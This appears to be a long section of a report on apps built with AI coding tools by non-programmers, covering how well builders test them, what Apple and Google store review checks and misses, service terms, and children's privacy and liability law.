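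The study excluded people without training, so its results are harder to apply to them. Every participant had completed an introductory computer science course and had already used AI for programming. If the trend continues below that level, untrained builders would do somewhat worse, but the drop could be much steeper than the correlation suggests. The students also had a working example to compare their app with, unlike the teacher with the reading app. Their apps had no server, so nobody could have left a database open.

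The example apps also displayed a notice showing how many of their features a student had tried so far. The researchers added it after a pilot with ten students, some of whom had overlooked features they were supposed to copy. In the main study, students had tried every feature of the example before 297 of their 300 submissions. No comparison group worked without the notice, so it may not be the only reason. Still, some people may test lightly because they don't know what they haven't tried, and an app-building service could show them.

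### Whether AI help makes people overconfident

Concern about overconfidence goes back to a Stanford experiment by Perry and colleagues, first released in 2022. People with AI help wrote less secure code and were more confident in it than people without help. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), the experiment used five programming tasks in three languages.

Later work mostly supports the finding about security, but the size of the effect is uncertain. *HiLDe* (2025) cites several studies in which programmers with AI help frequently wrote less secure code than those without it. But *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* describes an experiment in C in which the group with AI help produced only 10% more security bugs.

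Recent studies have found less confidence in AI-written code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports on interviews and coding sessions with 14 developers. Most said they didn't fully trust AI with security-sensitive work, and most rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. But none of them mentioned security in their first prompts, and only two noticed unstated security problems without a hint. Like the people in Fawzy and colleagues' survey, these developers mostly didn't act on their doubts, and doubts don't make an app safer for its users if the builder still doesn't test it.

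Fawzy and colleagues know of no study that directly measures how the gap between confidence and quality varies with experience, so the Stanford result still hasn't been tested directly among people who can't program. Non-programmers may be more overconfident than programmers because they know less about what can go wrong, or less overconfident because they know they can't read the code.

### What knowing the users can and cannot verify

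The best argument for letting teachers and clinicians build their own apps is that they know things software firms don't. The school-trips app, for example, applies rules that matter to the schools it serves. A class has between 10 and 27 pupils, only its own pupils can join its trips, and the teacher needs to see who hadn't paid by the day before. The app is also in Romanian, as was the whole conversation with the tool. A software firm probably wouldn't have found it worth building.

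Lin and Zou found similar knowledge among working teachers. One teacher extended a simple quiz to identify struggling students, common errors and what to teach next, so it would help her before, during and after a lesson. Teachers also knew when not to use an app, and some preferred "boring but reliable" traditional tools.

The argument has less direct evidence for patients, because none of these studies involved nurses or doctors building anything. Ahmed's calculator is an encouraging example, since it took clinical knowledge to see that the fluid rule was wrong.

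This kind of knowledge lets a builder judge whatever the app puts on the screen, but it is less help in deciding what to try. For *FlowCheck*, three AI systems built image galleries in which people could mark favourites. In all three, the marks had moved to different pictures after the page reloaded. Anyone could notice this in a few seconds, but a builder wouldn't think of reloading the page just from knowing their pupils. Other faults appeared only after a later change. All three systems built a task board where a task couldn't go straight from "not started" to "finished", and all three dropped that rule when asked to turn the board into a whiteboard. A builder who had tested the rule on the first version would have to think of testing it again.

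| Fault | What would reveal it | Who would probably find it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that upsets young children | Looking at the screen | A teacher |
| A right answer marked wrong | Typing the answers pupils really give | A teacher who tries more than the first question |
| Saved favourites that move to other pictures | Reloading the page | Anyone who thinks of it |
| A deletion that removes other records | Deleting a test entry and checking every related page | A programmer, or a builder following a checklist |
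| Pupils' records that strangers can read | Sending the database a request from outside the page | Someone with security training |

A checklist could help with the middle rows of this table. A builder can reload a page, type a date by hand or repeat earlier tests without knowing how to program. The last row is harder because the builder has to know that the database answers requests from outside the page. One non-professional in the videos Chou and colleagues studied dealt with this by asking professional developers to look for security problems.

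An app's maker also knows less about its users once the app spreads. The teacher with the reading app can judge whether its words suit her 28 pupils, but a colleague's school may teach letters in a different order or have many children who are still learning the language. Teachers there could notice a poor fit if they test the app themselves instead of assuming she has already done it for them.

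## What app store review checks and what it misses

Apple and Google review apps before listing them in the App Store and Google Play. Most of their published criteria concern whether an app runs, whether its store page is accurate, and what data it collects.

### What an Apple reviewer sees

Apple's *About App Store security* lists the main steps in app review. Software scans each app for known malware. People check that the description and screenshots are accurate and that the app doesn't ask for sensitive data it doesn't need. Apps aimed at children get an extra check against Apple's data and safety rules. Apple also reviews every update, so its approval doesn't go out of date as quickly as a one-off review by a friend.

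Greg Bradley of the review team says in Apple's *Tips for preventing common review issues* that reviewers also try apps on physical devices, "the way a user would use them", not necessarily as a quality-assurance team would. This finds crashes, broken links and unfinished screens. According to Apple's *App Review* page, over 40% of unresolved issues fall under the rule on completeness, which covers such faults.

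If an app has accounts, the developer must give the reviewer access, usually through a demo account, which Bradley recommends filling with realistic content. If the teacher submitted her reading app, she would supply a login with a class of invented pupils. The reviewer, like the teacher, would see the same screens whether the database rule was correct, missing or faulty.

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require developers to turn on the back end before review, but only so that the app works while the reviewer uses it. Rule 1.6 makes developers responsible for keeping strangers out of the data through "appropriate security measures". Apple's descriptions of its review don't mention sending requests to the database from outside the app.

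Every app also needs a privacy policy, and its store page carries a label summarising what data it collects. The developer supplies the information for both. Apple does query some of these declarations. In November 2026, a developer on the *App Review* board of the Apple Developer Forums described correcting one after feedback from a reviewer. But the teacher could truthfully declare that her app collects names and reading scores and still leave the table open to anyone. An Australian audit of school-approved apps also found major problems with the accuracy of their privacy policies, as Bowman (2026) reports in *Audit finds school-approved apps harvesting student data within seconds*.

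### Apple's rules for children's and medical apps

Apple's Kids Category has stricter rules, and developers choose whether to enter it. Those who do pick an age band (5 and under, 6–8 or 9–11) and put purchases and outside links behind a "parental gate", a task that a young child can't do, such as a sum. Their apps may not send personal information to third parties, and Apple mostly bars outside advertising and analytics. Only apps in this category may use "For Kids" in their store listing. The age rating on any app's store page comes from the developer's own answers about its content, according to Apple's *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games*.

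These rules address real problems. Advertising was a main reason free apps scored worse on engagement in Meyer and colleagues' ratings, and a parental gate would stop a seven-year-old from following a link to a video site. In June 2026 Apple added a requirement that developers ensure age-appropriate experiences for children, according to ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026). But a reading app could follow all these rules and still teach the wrong sound for the letter c.

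Apple comes closest to checking an app's subject matter when the app is medical. Developers who claim that their app measures something about a user's health have to disclose their data and method, and Apple rejects the app if it can't validate them. A drug dosage calculator must either come from a drug manufacturer, hospital, university, insurer, pharmacy or other approved body, or have approval from a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration. A parent or a nurse working alone couldn't publish one without that regulator's approval.

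That rule probably keeps out some dangerous calculators, but it covers who made the app, not whether the doses are right. Apple says it has the rule because it needs to be sure someone will support and update the app over the long term. A medical school could meet the rule with a calculator that gets a guideline wrong, as Ahmed's fluid calculator did. Apple has no similar rule about who may publish a phonics or fractions app.

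### Google's 12 testers

Google requires anyone who opened a personal developer account after 13 November 2023 to run a closed test before publishing, with at least 12 testers who stay enrolled for 14 days in a row. Google's *App testing requirements for new personal developer accounts* suggests asking friends, family, colleagues or classmates, and recommends testers who resemble the intended users.

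The builder then fills in a form about whether the testers used all the features, what they reported and what the builder changed in response. Google can demand more testing if the testers weren't active enough, but otherwise it relies on the builder's account of what the testers found. Google's own review, which usually takes up to seven days, checks whether the app complies with its policies, and Google warns that "review is not a troubleshooting step".

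For an app like the teacher's, the closed test may be the most useful thing either store requires. She could enrol 12 of her 28 families. In two weeks of homework, some child would probably hear the synthetic voice say "see" for the c in "cat", and a parent might notice. With the fractions game, children would type 2/4 even if nobody had planned to test it. But the testers would see only their own screens, so they wouldn't notice the open database. Parents may also be too polite to complain to their child's teacher.

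When a developer declares that an app is for children, Google applies its Families policy and reviews the app further, according to the game maker Wellgames' *Teacher Approved Apps for Kids*. Like Apple's children's rules, the policy covers advertising, privacy and suitable content. The developer's declaration decides which rules apply, so Google has to notice when a developer fails to list children as users.

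### The Teacher Approved badge

Google also runs Teacher Approved, the only store programme covered here in which teachers rate apps. Teachers and specialists in children's education and media judge apps for children under 13, and those they approve get a badge and may appear on a Kids tab. Google's *Build Teacher Approved apps* lists criteria that include age-appropriate language, an interface that children can use, and support for healthy development "with or without a focus on education". It gives "learning impact" as one example of that support.

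The experts rate an app after it is published, and their rating doesn't affect whether it stays in the store. Google excludes apps from the rating if they are designed mainly for classroom use, teach a language, are meant to be used with an adult, or have too few downloads. A reading app used by 28 families would almost certainly have too few. But once an app has the badge, the experts review it again after every update.

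Zomer and Kerssens (2025), in *Educational legitimacy in the platform economy*, took Google's course for developers and found no concrete criteria for judging educational value. The closest was "enrichment", which they thought was vague. They also interviewed five people who worked for children's app makers. All five thought that some approved apps weren't good enough, and they said the process gave no feedback on rejections. The sample is small, and some interviewees may have wanted the badge for their own apps, but the lack of criteria is visible in Google's own material.

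In *Google promotes ‘teacher approved’ apps for kids. Here’s what parents should know*, Zomer and Kerssens cite Paw Patrol Rescue World, which had the "teacher approved" badge although its developer listed it as an action-adventure game. They couldn't establish how many of the raters are teachers, and Google didn't answer questions about this before the article's deadline. Still, a teacher who plays a fractions game is more likely than an ordinary reviewer to try 2/4. The programme might do real good if it covered small apps and could keep faulty ones out.

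Many weak reading apps pass review at both app stores. The stores carry more than 9,000 apps that claim to help children with early reading, according to Flinders University's *Kids’ reading apps failing to deliver educational value* (2025). Speech pathologist Lisa Furlong and her colleagues studied a selection and found that most lacked the rigour to teach phonics effectively.

| Check | Does the app work? | Is the subject matter right? | Does it teach well? | Is the back end secure? |
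|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's malware scan | No | No | No | No |
| Apple's human review | Yes, as a user would try it | Only for some medical claims | No | No |
| Apple's Kids Category rules | No | No | No | No, but they limit data sharing |
| Privacy policies and labels | No | No | No | No |
| Google's closed test | Yes, with testers the builder picks | If a tester notices an error | If a tester notices a problem | No |
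| Google's policy review | Partly, such as crashes and missing screens | No | No | No |
| Teacher Approved | Partly, such as ease of use | Perhaps, if a rater notices an error | Partly, without published standards | No |

The table relies on the companies' published descriptions, and individual reviewers may do more.

### New apps, submissions and updates

About 235,800 new apps appeared in the App Store in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The Information reported these figures using data from the analytics company Sensor Tower, and 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* summarises its report. By the end of June, the total for the year had reached almost 560,000, compared with about 600,000 in all of 2025, according to TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps*.

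Nobody has counted how many of these apps came from people who can't program. The Information thought most of them probably relied on AI tools, but professionals use those too. Downloads have risen by only about 2% in 2026, so the typical new app probably has few users. That limits the harm from any one app, though a reading game that a whole school uses every evening would barely change total downloads.

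These are counts of new apps, meaning apps in the store for the first time. A submission is anything a developer sends in for review, including a corrected version after a rejection. An update is a new version of an app already in the store. If Apple accepts an app on its third submission and the developer then releases an update every month for a year, that makes one new app, 12 updates and 15 submissions.

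News reports often mix these up. The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple's App Store, and Apple is fighting back* describes the 84% as growth in new apps submitted. Burkhardt (2026), in *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*, repeats a figure from Apple's developer conference of over 1,000 apps submitted every hour. That would be 168,000 a week, but the App Store gained only about 21,500 new apps a week in the first half of the year. Most of the 168,000 must have been updates, resubmissions or apps that were never published.

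In April, an Apple spokesperson said the company had received more than 200,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks. In October, Apple's count was 378,000 a week, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026). The increase is about eight times the weekly number of new apps in the first half of the year, so most of it probably came from updates and repeat submissions.

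### How long developers wait

Apple states on its website that it reviews 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours on average, but its spokespeople said in April and July that 90% clear within 48 hours. They also denied that reviews were getting slower. In October, Apple said reviews took an average of 1.5 days for all apps and 14 hours for minor updates.

Many developers report much longer waits. The Next Web reported waits of seven to 30 days or more in March. In October, several small and mid-sized game studios told Mobilegamer.biz they had waited up to several weeks. One studio had five apps waiting for more than a week, although Google had approved all of them within 24 hours. The same month, a developer on the Apple Developer Forums had waited 15 days after fixing minor faults, and on 5 December another was still waiting after ten days. A relatively new developer put the average at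 closer to five days in *App review expectations*, a post on Apple's developer site.

People with quick approvals have less reason to post on a forum, so the complaints can't be used to tell how long review typically takes. Choicely, which sells an app-building product, reports in *How Long Does App Review Take?* (2026) that tracked submissions averaged between about six and 15 hours in the queue during 2026, plus one or two hours in review.

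Apple's figures and the complaints can both be right. Suppose that the fastest 90% of submissions take 14 hours on average, which is Apple's figure for minor updates. For the overall average to be 36 hours, the other 10% would have to take

$$\frac{36 - 0.9 \times 14}{0.1} = 234 \text{ hours},$$

or nearly ten days. The 14 hours is an assumption, but it shows how a wait of a week or more can hide behind a good average.

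First-time builders are the most likely to be in that slow group. Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that it gives priority to updates of existing apps and that some new apps take longer because they need more scrutiny. One studio with a five-year-old game had noticed no slowdown in its updates. If 10% of October's submissions took more than 48 hours, that would be about 38,000 a week, more than the number of new apps that reached the store each week earlier in the year. Apple's 90% figure could therefore be true even if every new app took more than two days.

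The Next Web found that most of the delay came before a reviewer picked up the app, so a long wait doesn't mean a thorough review. The wait averaged 1.5 days in both April and October, even though Apple was handling nearly twice as many submissions by October. Apple says it has expanded its use of automation. Its spokesperson said in April that a human still has to review every submission, but the published figures don't show how long that person spends on each one.

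### Two rules that affect app-building services

Two of Apple's rules apply directly to vibe coding. One of them, rule 2.5.2, bars apps from downloading or running code that changes what they do, with a limited exception for apps that teach programming. The rule protects the review process, because a reviewer's approval means little if the app can change afterward into a different one.

An app-building service that works on a phone breaks the rule because it writes new software on request and runs it. In March 2026 Apple blocked updates to the apps of two such services, Replit and Vibecode. On 30 March it removed Anything, an app that let people make small tools by describing them. Anything's co-founder, Dhruv Amin, said Apple had been refusing its updates since December. He had tried showing the generated tools in a web browser instead of inside the app, but Apple refused that version too.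 Apple said it wasn't singling out vibe coding and was only stopping apps from changing after review.

Under rule 4.2.6, Apple rejects an app made with a template or an "app generation service" unless the provider of the app's content submits it directly. The teacher therefore has to submit the reading app and answer the reviewer's questions herself, rather than have Lovable submit it for her.

This discourages services from flooding the store with near-identical apps, and it gives Apple a named person to contact. But that person may never have heard of row-level security. If a reviewer did ask how she protects the pupils' records, the teacher would probably have to paste the question into the app-building service and send back the coding model's answer.

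Neither rule requires an app's content to be correct. Apple could approve a fractions game that wrongly rejects 2/4 as an answer, as long as the game downloaded no new code and the parent who made it submitted it. Under 2.5.2, Apple would block an accurate game that downloaded new code for each lesson.

### What reviewers have missed and caught

In November 2026 Apple removed 19 apps that hid tools for making sexual deepfakes behind ordinary features, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). WIRED had traced a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains, many of them posing as everyday services such as language tuition or workout coaching. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes WIRED's explanation that after each download the app contacted a server, which decided whether to show that user the innocent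 version or the explicit one. Arriving from an advertisement on one of Meta's platforms could trigger the explicit version. The network had been publishing apps for about a year.

Apple already banned hidden features and had tightened its guidelines against this kind of bait-and-switch in October. Tsai argues that App Review "is not actually capable of defending against bait-and-switch", which seems right when a server can treat a reviewer differently from a customer. Reviewers can also miss problems in the app of a teacher who isn't trying to fool anyone, because what an app shows can depend on its server, and Apple doesn't control what the server sends after approval. If the reading app fetches its word lists from the database, the teacher could add a list with mistakes a week after approval, and no reviewer would see it.

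The clearest evidence about back ends comes from Firehound, a public directory where the security lab CovertLabs lists iPhone apps with exposed data. heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* reports that Firehound listed 198 apps at the time and that data was accessible in 196 of them. The directory included education and health apps. The worst case, the AI chatbot Chat & Ask AI, exposed 406 million records from more than 18 million users, including names, e-mail addresses and complete chat histories.

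The usual cause was a misconfigured database or cloud storage, much like the missing rule in the reading app. CovertLabs' criteria for choosing apps are unclear, so its figure of 196 out of 198 can't be used to estimate how many apps in the store leak. It also isn't known how many of these apps were vibe-coded, but all of them had passed Apple's review. heise online concludes that Apple apparently checks mainly for malware and compliance with its rules, and doesn't check developers' back ends. The number of apps can't fully explain the lack of back-end checks, since UpGuard tested about 300,000 sites for open Supabase tables.

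Caddora's *Seventeen store rejections in three months* (2026) records some of the things app store reviewers object to. Caddora is a one-person studio that builds apps with AI coding tools, and its developer logged every store rejection between 22 August and 23 November 2026.

| Reason | App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| The listing's name, words or pictures | 7 | 1 |
| How the app works | 5 | 2 |
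| Reviewer couldn't reach part of the app | 1 | 0 |
| Testing requirement for new accounts | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 4 |

Seven of Apple's objections were to listings, such as the word "Mac" in an app's subtitle, the word "Android" in an iPhone app's update notes, and a price in a screenshot. One of the seven was only an automatic refusal of a name that another app already had. Five other objections were about how an app worked, including an iPhone app that didn't run properly on an iPad and an app that didn't show its subscription price.

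Google's reviewers caught the most important safety problem. They rejected a car app twice, first because people could use it on the phone while the phone was connected to the car, and then because the car's screen told the driver to use the phone. They caught the problem because they had a specific rule to apply and could see the fault on the screen.

None of the 17 entries concerns wrong content or records that strangers could read. Caddora's apps may have had no such faults, but the log can't confirm this because it covers only what the stores objected to, and nobody audited the apps independently. The studio's translation tools, phone cleaners and car apps are also very different from a reading app for children. The log shows what reviewers focused on for one developer, and we would need many more logs to know whether that is typical.

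### The best case for store review

Apple describes review as one layer of protection among several, and doesn't claim that it makes an app correct. It admits that its measures "can never be perfect". The iPhone itself limits what a malicious app can do, and customers' reviews and reports can expose one that showed no malicious behavior during review. Apple can then remove the app immediately and notify the people who downloaded it.

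That is more than most of the apps in the security firms' scans had. SpaceXSI, for example, left most of the open Grok apps online. An app store also knows who its developers are and requires them to publish contact details, so a parent who finds a mistake can tell the developer.

Review also works well against the faults it was designed to catch. Apple wants to keep out malware, scams, broken apps and advertising aimed at small children, and a person tapping through an app can spot many of these. Testing the phonics in every reading app would take thousands of literacy specialists, and developers already complain about the queue, so Apple can reasonably decide that it can't be every app's subject expert. But a parent may take an app's place in the store, or a Teacher Approved badge, as a sign that an expert has checked what it teaches.

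### Apps that never go to a store

These checks apply only to apps that go through a store, and nearly all the vibe-coded apps that Deng and colleagues found were web apps. When the teacher presses "Publish", her reading app goes straight to a web address. Neither Apple nor Google reviews it, although the children will probably open it on an iPad or an Android phone.

Many more new apps may be published outside the stores than in them. The rough estimate of 135,000 new public Lovable apps a week is about six times the App Store's weekly gain in the first half of 2026. Lovable would still add more apps than the App Store if only 2% of its new projects went live.

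Apple even points small projects towards the web. It tells developers that the App Store isn't the best place for an app meant for family and friends, and it may reject one that serves only a small niche or is little more than a repackaged website. The reading app could fail on all three counts. Apple's guidelines also remind developers that "for everything else there is always the open Internet," and a parent whose dosage calculator Apple rejected could publish it as a website the same day.

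## Who is legally responsible for the app

The official record of CVE-2025-48757, the 2025 flaw in Lovable-made sites, is tagged "disputed". According to NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Lovable objects because each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". Its stated objection isn't about whether strangers could reach the databases. The tag records the disagreement without settling it, and it doesn't bind any court or regulator. Intruder's copy of the record still had the tag at the end of November 2026.

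Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, agrees with Lovable that the builder carries the security burden, writing that the design of these apps "shifts the security burden to the implementor of the application". But Palmer counts the result as a critical vulnerability in Lovable's product. The dispute is whether a company can leave this duty with customers who never see the database rules that its product writes for them. Under the contracts it can, but whether the law allows it depends on who the builder is and where she lives.

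### What builders agree to when they sign up

Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026) make builders "solely responsible for reviewing, validating, and using any AI Output". Builders also agree not to use the output in medical, legal, financial or safety-critical settings without appropriate review. The teacher with the reading app accepted these terms when she opened her account, so under them she is responsible for reviewing code she can't understand.

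The terms also limit Lovable's total liability, as far as the law allows, to what the builder paid in the previous 12 months. A builder paying $25 a month could recover at most $300, and one on the free plan could recover nothing. The limit also covers faults in Lovable's own systems, like the one that exposed users' source code and database credentials in 2026. The builder, however, must cover Lovable's losses from claims that arise because she broke the law.

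The 28 families never agreed to these terms, so the limit doesn't automatically apply to a family's claim against Lovable, although the family would still need a legal basis for the claim. Under Lovable's *Privacy Policy* (2026), a parent who wants a child's records deleted has to ask whoever made the app.

Replit's *Shared responsibility model* divides responsibility unusually plainly, in a table that assigns each task to "Replit", "You" (the builder) or both. Replit generates the code, and the builder is responsible for verifying that it is correct and secure. Of the 17 tasks listed for published apps, the builder alone is responsible for nine, including access control, legal compliance and penetration testing (attacking the app to look for weaknesses). Replit alone is responsible for four, including encryption and backups, and the two share the other four.

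Replit says it leaves some tasks to builders because they "depend on context only you have". This is fair for access rules, because Replit can't know whether one teacher should see another's class. It advises builders to tell its agent who should have access to what, which the teacher could do in a sentence. But it also advises them to read the generated code, especially the parts that handle logins and data. Penetration testing also needs much less local knowledge, because a stranger's request for every row of a table looks much the same at any school.

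Base44's *Terms of Service* (2026) go further than the other two. They make customers responsible for their access settings even where Base44's own defaults allow public access. They also forbid customers to "probe, scan, or test the vulnerability" of the platform or any network connected to it. Base44 presumably wants to stop attacks on its own systems, but a cautious builder could read this as a ban on the test she most needs, which is sending her own database a request as a stranger would.

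The age limits in these terms mainly concern who may build apps. Lovable's *Platform Rules* (2026) and Base44's *Responsible use policy* ban content that harms or exploits children, but neither has a rule about ordinary apps made for children. According to the terms archive ConductAtlas, Replit makes anyone who publishes an app responsible for complying with COPPA, the US children's privacy law.

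| Service | Who must check the generated code | Who may open an account | Rules on apps for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | The builder | Adults under the privacy policy, though the terms allow minors with a parent's permission | Bans harmful content, nothing on children's apps as such |
| Replit | The builder | People aged 13 and over, with a parent's consent below 18 | The publisher must comply with COPPA |
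| Base44 | The builder | People aged 13 and over, or 16 and over in the EU | Bans exploiting minors, nothing on children's apps as such |

### What the model developers allow

The companies that make the models say more about children, but mostly about apps in which a child talks to a model. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid using its services in an app that is aimed at under-18s or that they are likely to use. The terms also forbid using the services for clinical practice, medical advice or anything that needs a medical-device regulator's approval.

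A tutor that sends each child's question to Gemini would clearly break that rule. The reading app is a harder case because the model only wrote its code. If "as part of" covers that too, nobody may use Google AI Studio to write a children's app. Google may not have meant that, but a teacher who read the terms carefully would have trouble telling whether they allow the reading app.

Anthropic lets organisations offer minors products that use its models. It expects safeguards such as age checks, content filters and monitoring, and it requires organisations to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system. It also makes organisations responsible for complying with COPPA. Anthropic promises periodic audits and may suspend an account after continued violations. These audits are the closest thing to an outside check in any of these documents, but they come after release and concern how children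 use the model, so they wouldn't reveal an unprotected database table of pupil records in an app that doesn't run a model.

Anthropic's *K12 Terms* require schools that use the company's own service to tell users not to rely on the model's factual claims without checking them independently. A seven-year-old can't follow that advice, though it is reasonable for a teacher preparing a lesson.

### The US children's privacy rule

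The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) covers personal information that websites and apps collect from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it through a rule, which it amended in April 2025. Most companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply fully, according to Mondaq's *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect*.

The *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, as published in eCFR, the US government's online text, applies to "operators". It defines an operator as a person who runs a website or online service for commercial purposes and collects or keeps its users' personal information. An individual counts as a person, and the definition sets no minimum number of users or amount of revenue. It excludes non-profits that are exempt from the FTC's main consumer-protection law, and probably also excludes hobbyists with nothing to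 sell. But a free app that earns money from advertising is still a business.

The operator of a children's app has to tell parents what data it collects and get their verifiable consent before collecting it. An operator who sells subscriptions can get consent easily, because a parent's card payment can count as consent if the card company notifies the account holder of each transaction. The operator of a free app needs another method, such as a signed form or an e-mail with a follow-up confirmation.

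The operator also needs a written security programme that suits the size of the business and the sensitivity of the data. It must appoint someone to run the programme, assess the risks at least once a year and regularly test whether the protections work. A sole trader would have to appoint herself. Thorough testing would include checking what a stranger can read from her database, but the rule doesn't list that check and she may not know it exists.

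Before a supplier handles children's data for her, she must also satisfy herself that it can keep the data secure and get written assurances that it will take reasonable measures. But Lovable says in its standard terms that it can't guarantee the security of its services. Its privacy policy does describe encryption, access controls and monitoring, but a careful sole trader would probably want a separate agreement.

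She could also collect less of the data the rule covers. Personal information includes a child's full name, photograph or voice recording, and anything collected from the child and combined with such an identifier, so reading scores stored with a full name count too. If the app identified each pupil only by a made-up name such as "Blue Fox" and took no contact details, it would hold far less regulated data, and a leak would do less harm.

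No official inspects the app before children use it. The FTC approves voluntary "safe harbor" schemes, run by industry groups or others, which set their own rules for members. Each scheme must arrange an independent review of every member's privacy and security practices at least once a year and publish a list of the apps it has certified. A school could look for an app on that list, but the review wouldn't cover whether the phonics were right, because the rule concerns data.

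The FTC can seek civil penalties for a violation, as it can for breaches of its other rules against unfair or deceptive practices. The rule contains nothing about compensating the child.

The FTC's position on schools is less settled. In 2024 it proposed an exception that would let schools authorise data collection in place of parents. FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) explains that the US Education Department was planning its own changes to the rules on pupils' records. The final text has no school exception, and FTC's *COPPA Final Rule* (2025) confirms that the FTC also dropped the related disclosure duties. A company selling a reading app to schools still has to rely on older FTC guidance, which lets a school consent for parents when the company uses the data only for education.

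### Where European law draws the line

Price matters much less in European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU, has no general exemption for non-profits or free apps. It does exempt "purely personal or household activity", but the EU's Court of Justice read that phrase narrowly in 2003. Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer, had put details about fellow parish workers on a home page, and the court held that publishing them to an unlimited audience wasn't a household activity. A parent who tracks only her own children's reading is exempt, but one who stores the names of children from 28 families probably isn't.

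Under the GDPR, the main duties fall on whoever decides why and how an app uses personal data. Lovable says that this is the builder and that Lovable only processes the data on her behalf. The builder must protect the data, and she normally has 72 hours to report a leak that puts people at risk. The host also has security duties. If the builder's plans carry a high risk, she must assess them first, but most apps don't need a regulator's permission. People who suffer damage can claim compensation.

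The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective app won't have to prove that its maker was careless. But the directive covers only apps supplied commercially, and only death, injury, and damage to property or data. A privacy leak doesn't qualify by itself, and neither does teaching a child something false about fractions.

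Two other EU laws have limited relevance to the reading app. As adopted, the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for commercial digital products from December 2027, but it lets most makers assess their own products and may not cover an app that people only open in a browser. The AI Act regulates AI systems and counts some educational ones as high-risk, including those that evaluate what pupils have learned. A reading game with no AI running inside it isn't an AI system, even if AI wrote all its code.

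Health apps are the main kind of app that may need an outside check. In the EU, Britain and the US, a calculator meant to guide treatment can count as a medical device. Depending on the risk, a regulator or an approved assessor may have to examine it before release. To protect children, Utah and Texas passed laws in 2025 that require app stores to check users' ages, but the reading app isn't in a store.

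### One reading app, three builders

Suppose three people publish identical copies of the reading app, each with a table of names and scores. A parent shares it free with her son's class, a teacher uses it for homework at her school, and a sole trader sells subscriptions to families.

| | Parent, free for one class | Teacher, at her own school | Sole trader, paid subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
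| US children's privacy rule | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply at a state or non-profit school | Applies in full |
| GDPR in the EU and Britain | Probably applies | Applies, usually to the school | Applies |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply | Applies if the app causes a listed kind of harm |
| The service's contract | She is responsible | She or the school is responsible | She is responsible |
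| Outsider who must check the app before release | Nobody | Nobody, unless the school has its own rule | Nobody |

The parent has the fewest legal duties in the US, but the pupils' data is no safer with her. She may also break the terms of the service she uses without noticing. Base44 allows personal use on free accounts but limits paid accounts to trade, business or professional purposes. If she runs out of free credits and pays for a month to finish the game as a hobby, she breaks those terms.

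The teacher's legal responsibility depends on whether she is acting for the school. If she uses the app for homework she has set, the school will usually be responsible for the pupils' data under the GDPR, whether or not the head teacher knows the app exists. American schools have separate duties over pupils' records. Lovable may treat an account as the employer's if the teacher signs up with a work e-mail address, which gives the school a way to find the account. If she uses a private address, the school may not learn of the app until a parent complains.

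Her position gets more complicated once a second school's records are in the same database, because each school may assume the other has checked the app. No sale has taken place, so the US children's privacy rule probably still doesn't apply to her.

The sole trader has the most to do, and she is the only one of the three whom the American rule requires to test her security. That duty applies even if she has just 12 subscribers. The maker of a popular free app that holds the records of 10,000 pupils might have no such duty, although a leak would be no less harmful to a child because the app was free.

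None of the three has to show anyone that the app teaches the right sounds. A school may require a review before teachers use new software, and an app store would add its own checks. If the builder shares a web link and the school doesn't require a review, children will probably use the app before anyone but the builder has checked it.

### Liability afterwards or approval beforehand

One argument against requiring approval for every app is the number of inspectors it would take. At roughly 135,000 new public Lovable apps a week, inspecting each for half an hour would take 67,500 hours, or about 1,700 people working full time, and Lovable is only one service. Half an hour also isn't long enough to test a database and listen to every phonics exercise, and the approval would lapse as soon as the builder asked the AI for a change, even one as small as a new badge.

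Approval would also be hardest for the people with the least money and time. A large publisher can spread the cost over thousands of schools, but the Romanian teacher who made the school-trips app might well have gone back to a spreadsheet if she had needed to pay a fee and wait months for an official's decision after all her testing. When a useful small app is never published, pupils lose its benefits, though nobody records that as harm.

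Liability costs nothing to administer until something goes wrong, and it places no burden on people who make harmless apps such as quizzes and rotas. It should also make builders careful, because they may have to pay for harm their apps cause. For that to work, a builder has to know about the risk, expect someone to trace the harm to her, and have enough money to pay for it.

Take invented figures for the sole trader. There is a one in ten chance that her database will leak, a leak would do $20,000 of harm to the families, and a security review that would prevent it costs $500. The families' expected loss is

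$$0.10 \times 20{,}000 = \$2{,}000,$$

so the review is well worth its price. But a stranger's request leaves few signs that a builder would notice. If only one leak in twenty leads to a successful claim, her own expected loss is

$$0.10 \times 0.05 \times 20{,}000 = \$100.$$

She saves money by skipping the review, even if she knows about database rules and has $20,000. The parent and the teacher have even less reason to pay for a review. The expected damages for a fractions game that rejects 2/4 are close to zero, because a court is unlikely to award damages for discouraging a nine-year-old.

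The service that wrote and hosts the app is better able than the builder to find such a leak and pay for it, but its contract leaves most of the cost with the builder. The case for making a service share liability, as Khan wanted for the exam platform, is strongest where the service advertises the app. Making services liable for everything their customers publish could lead them to ban children's apps altogether, because that would be the cheapest response. A ban would remove the risk, but teachers would lose the tool.

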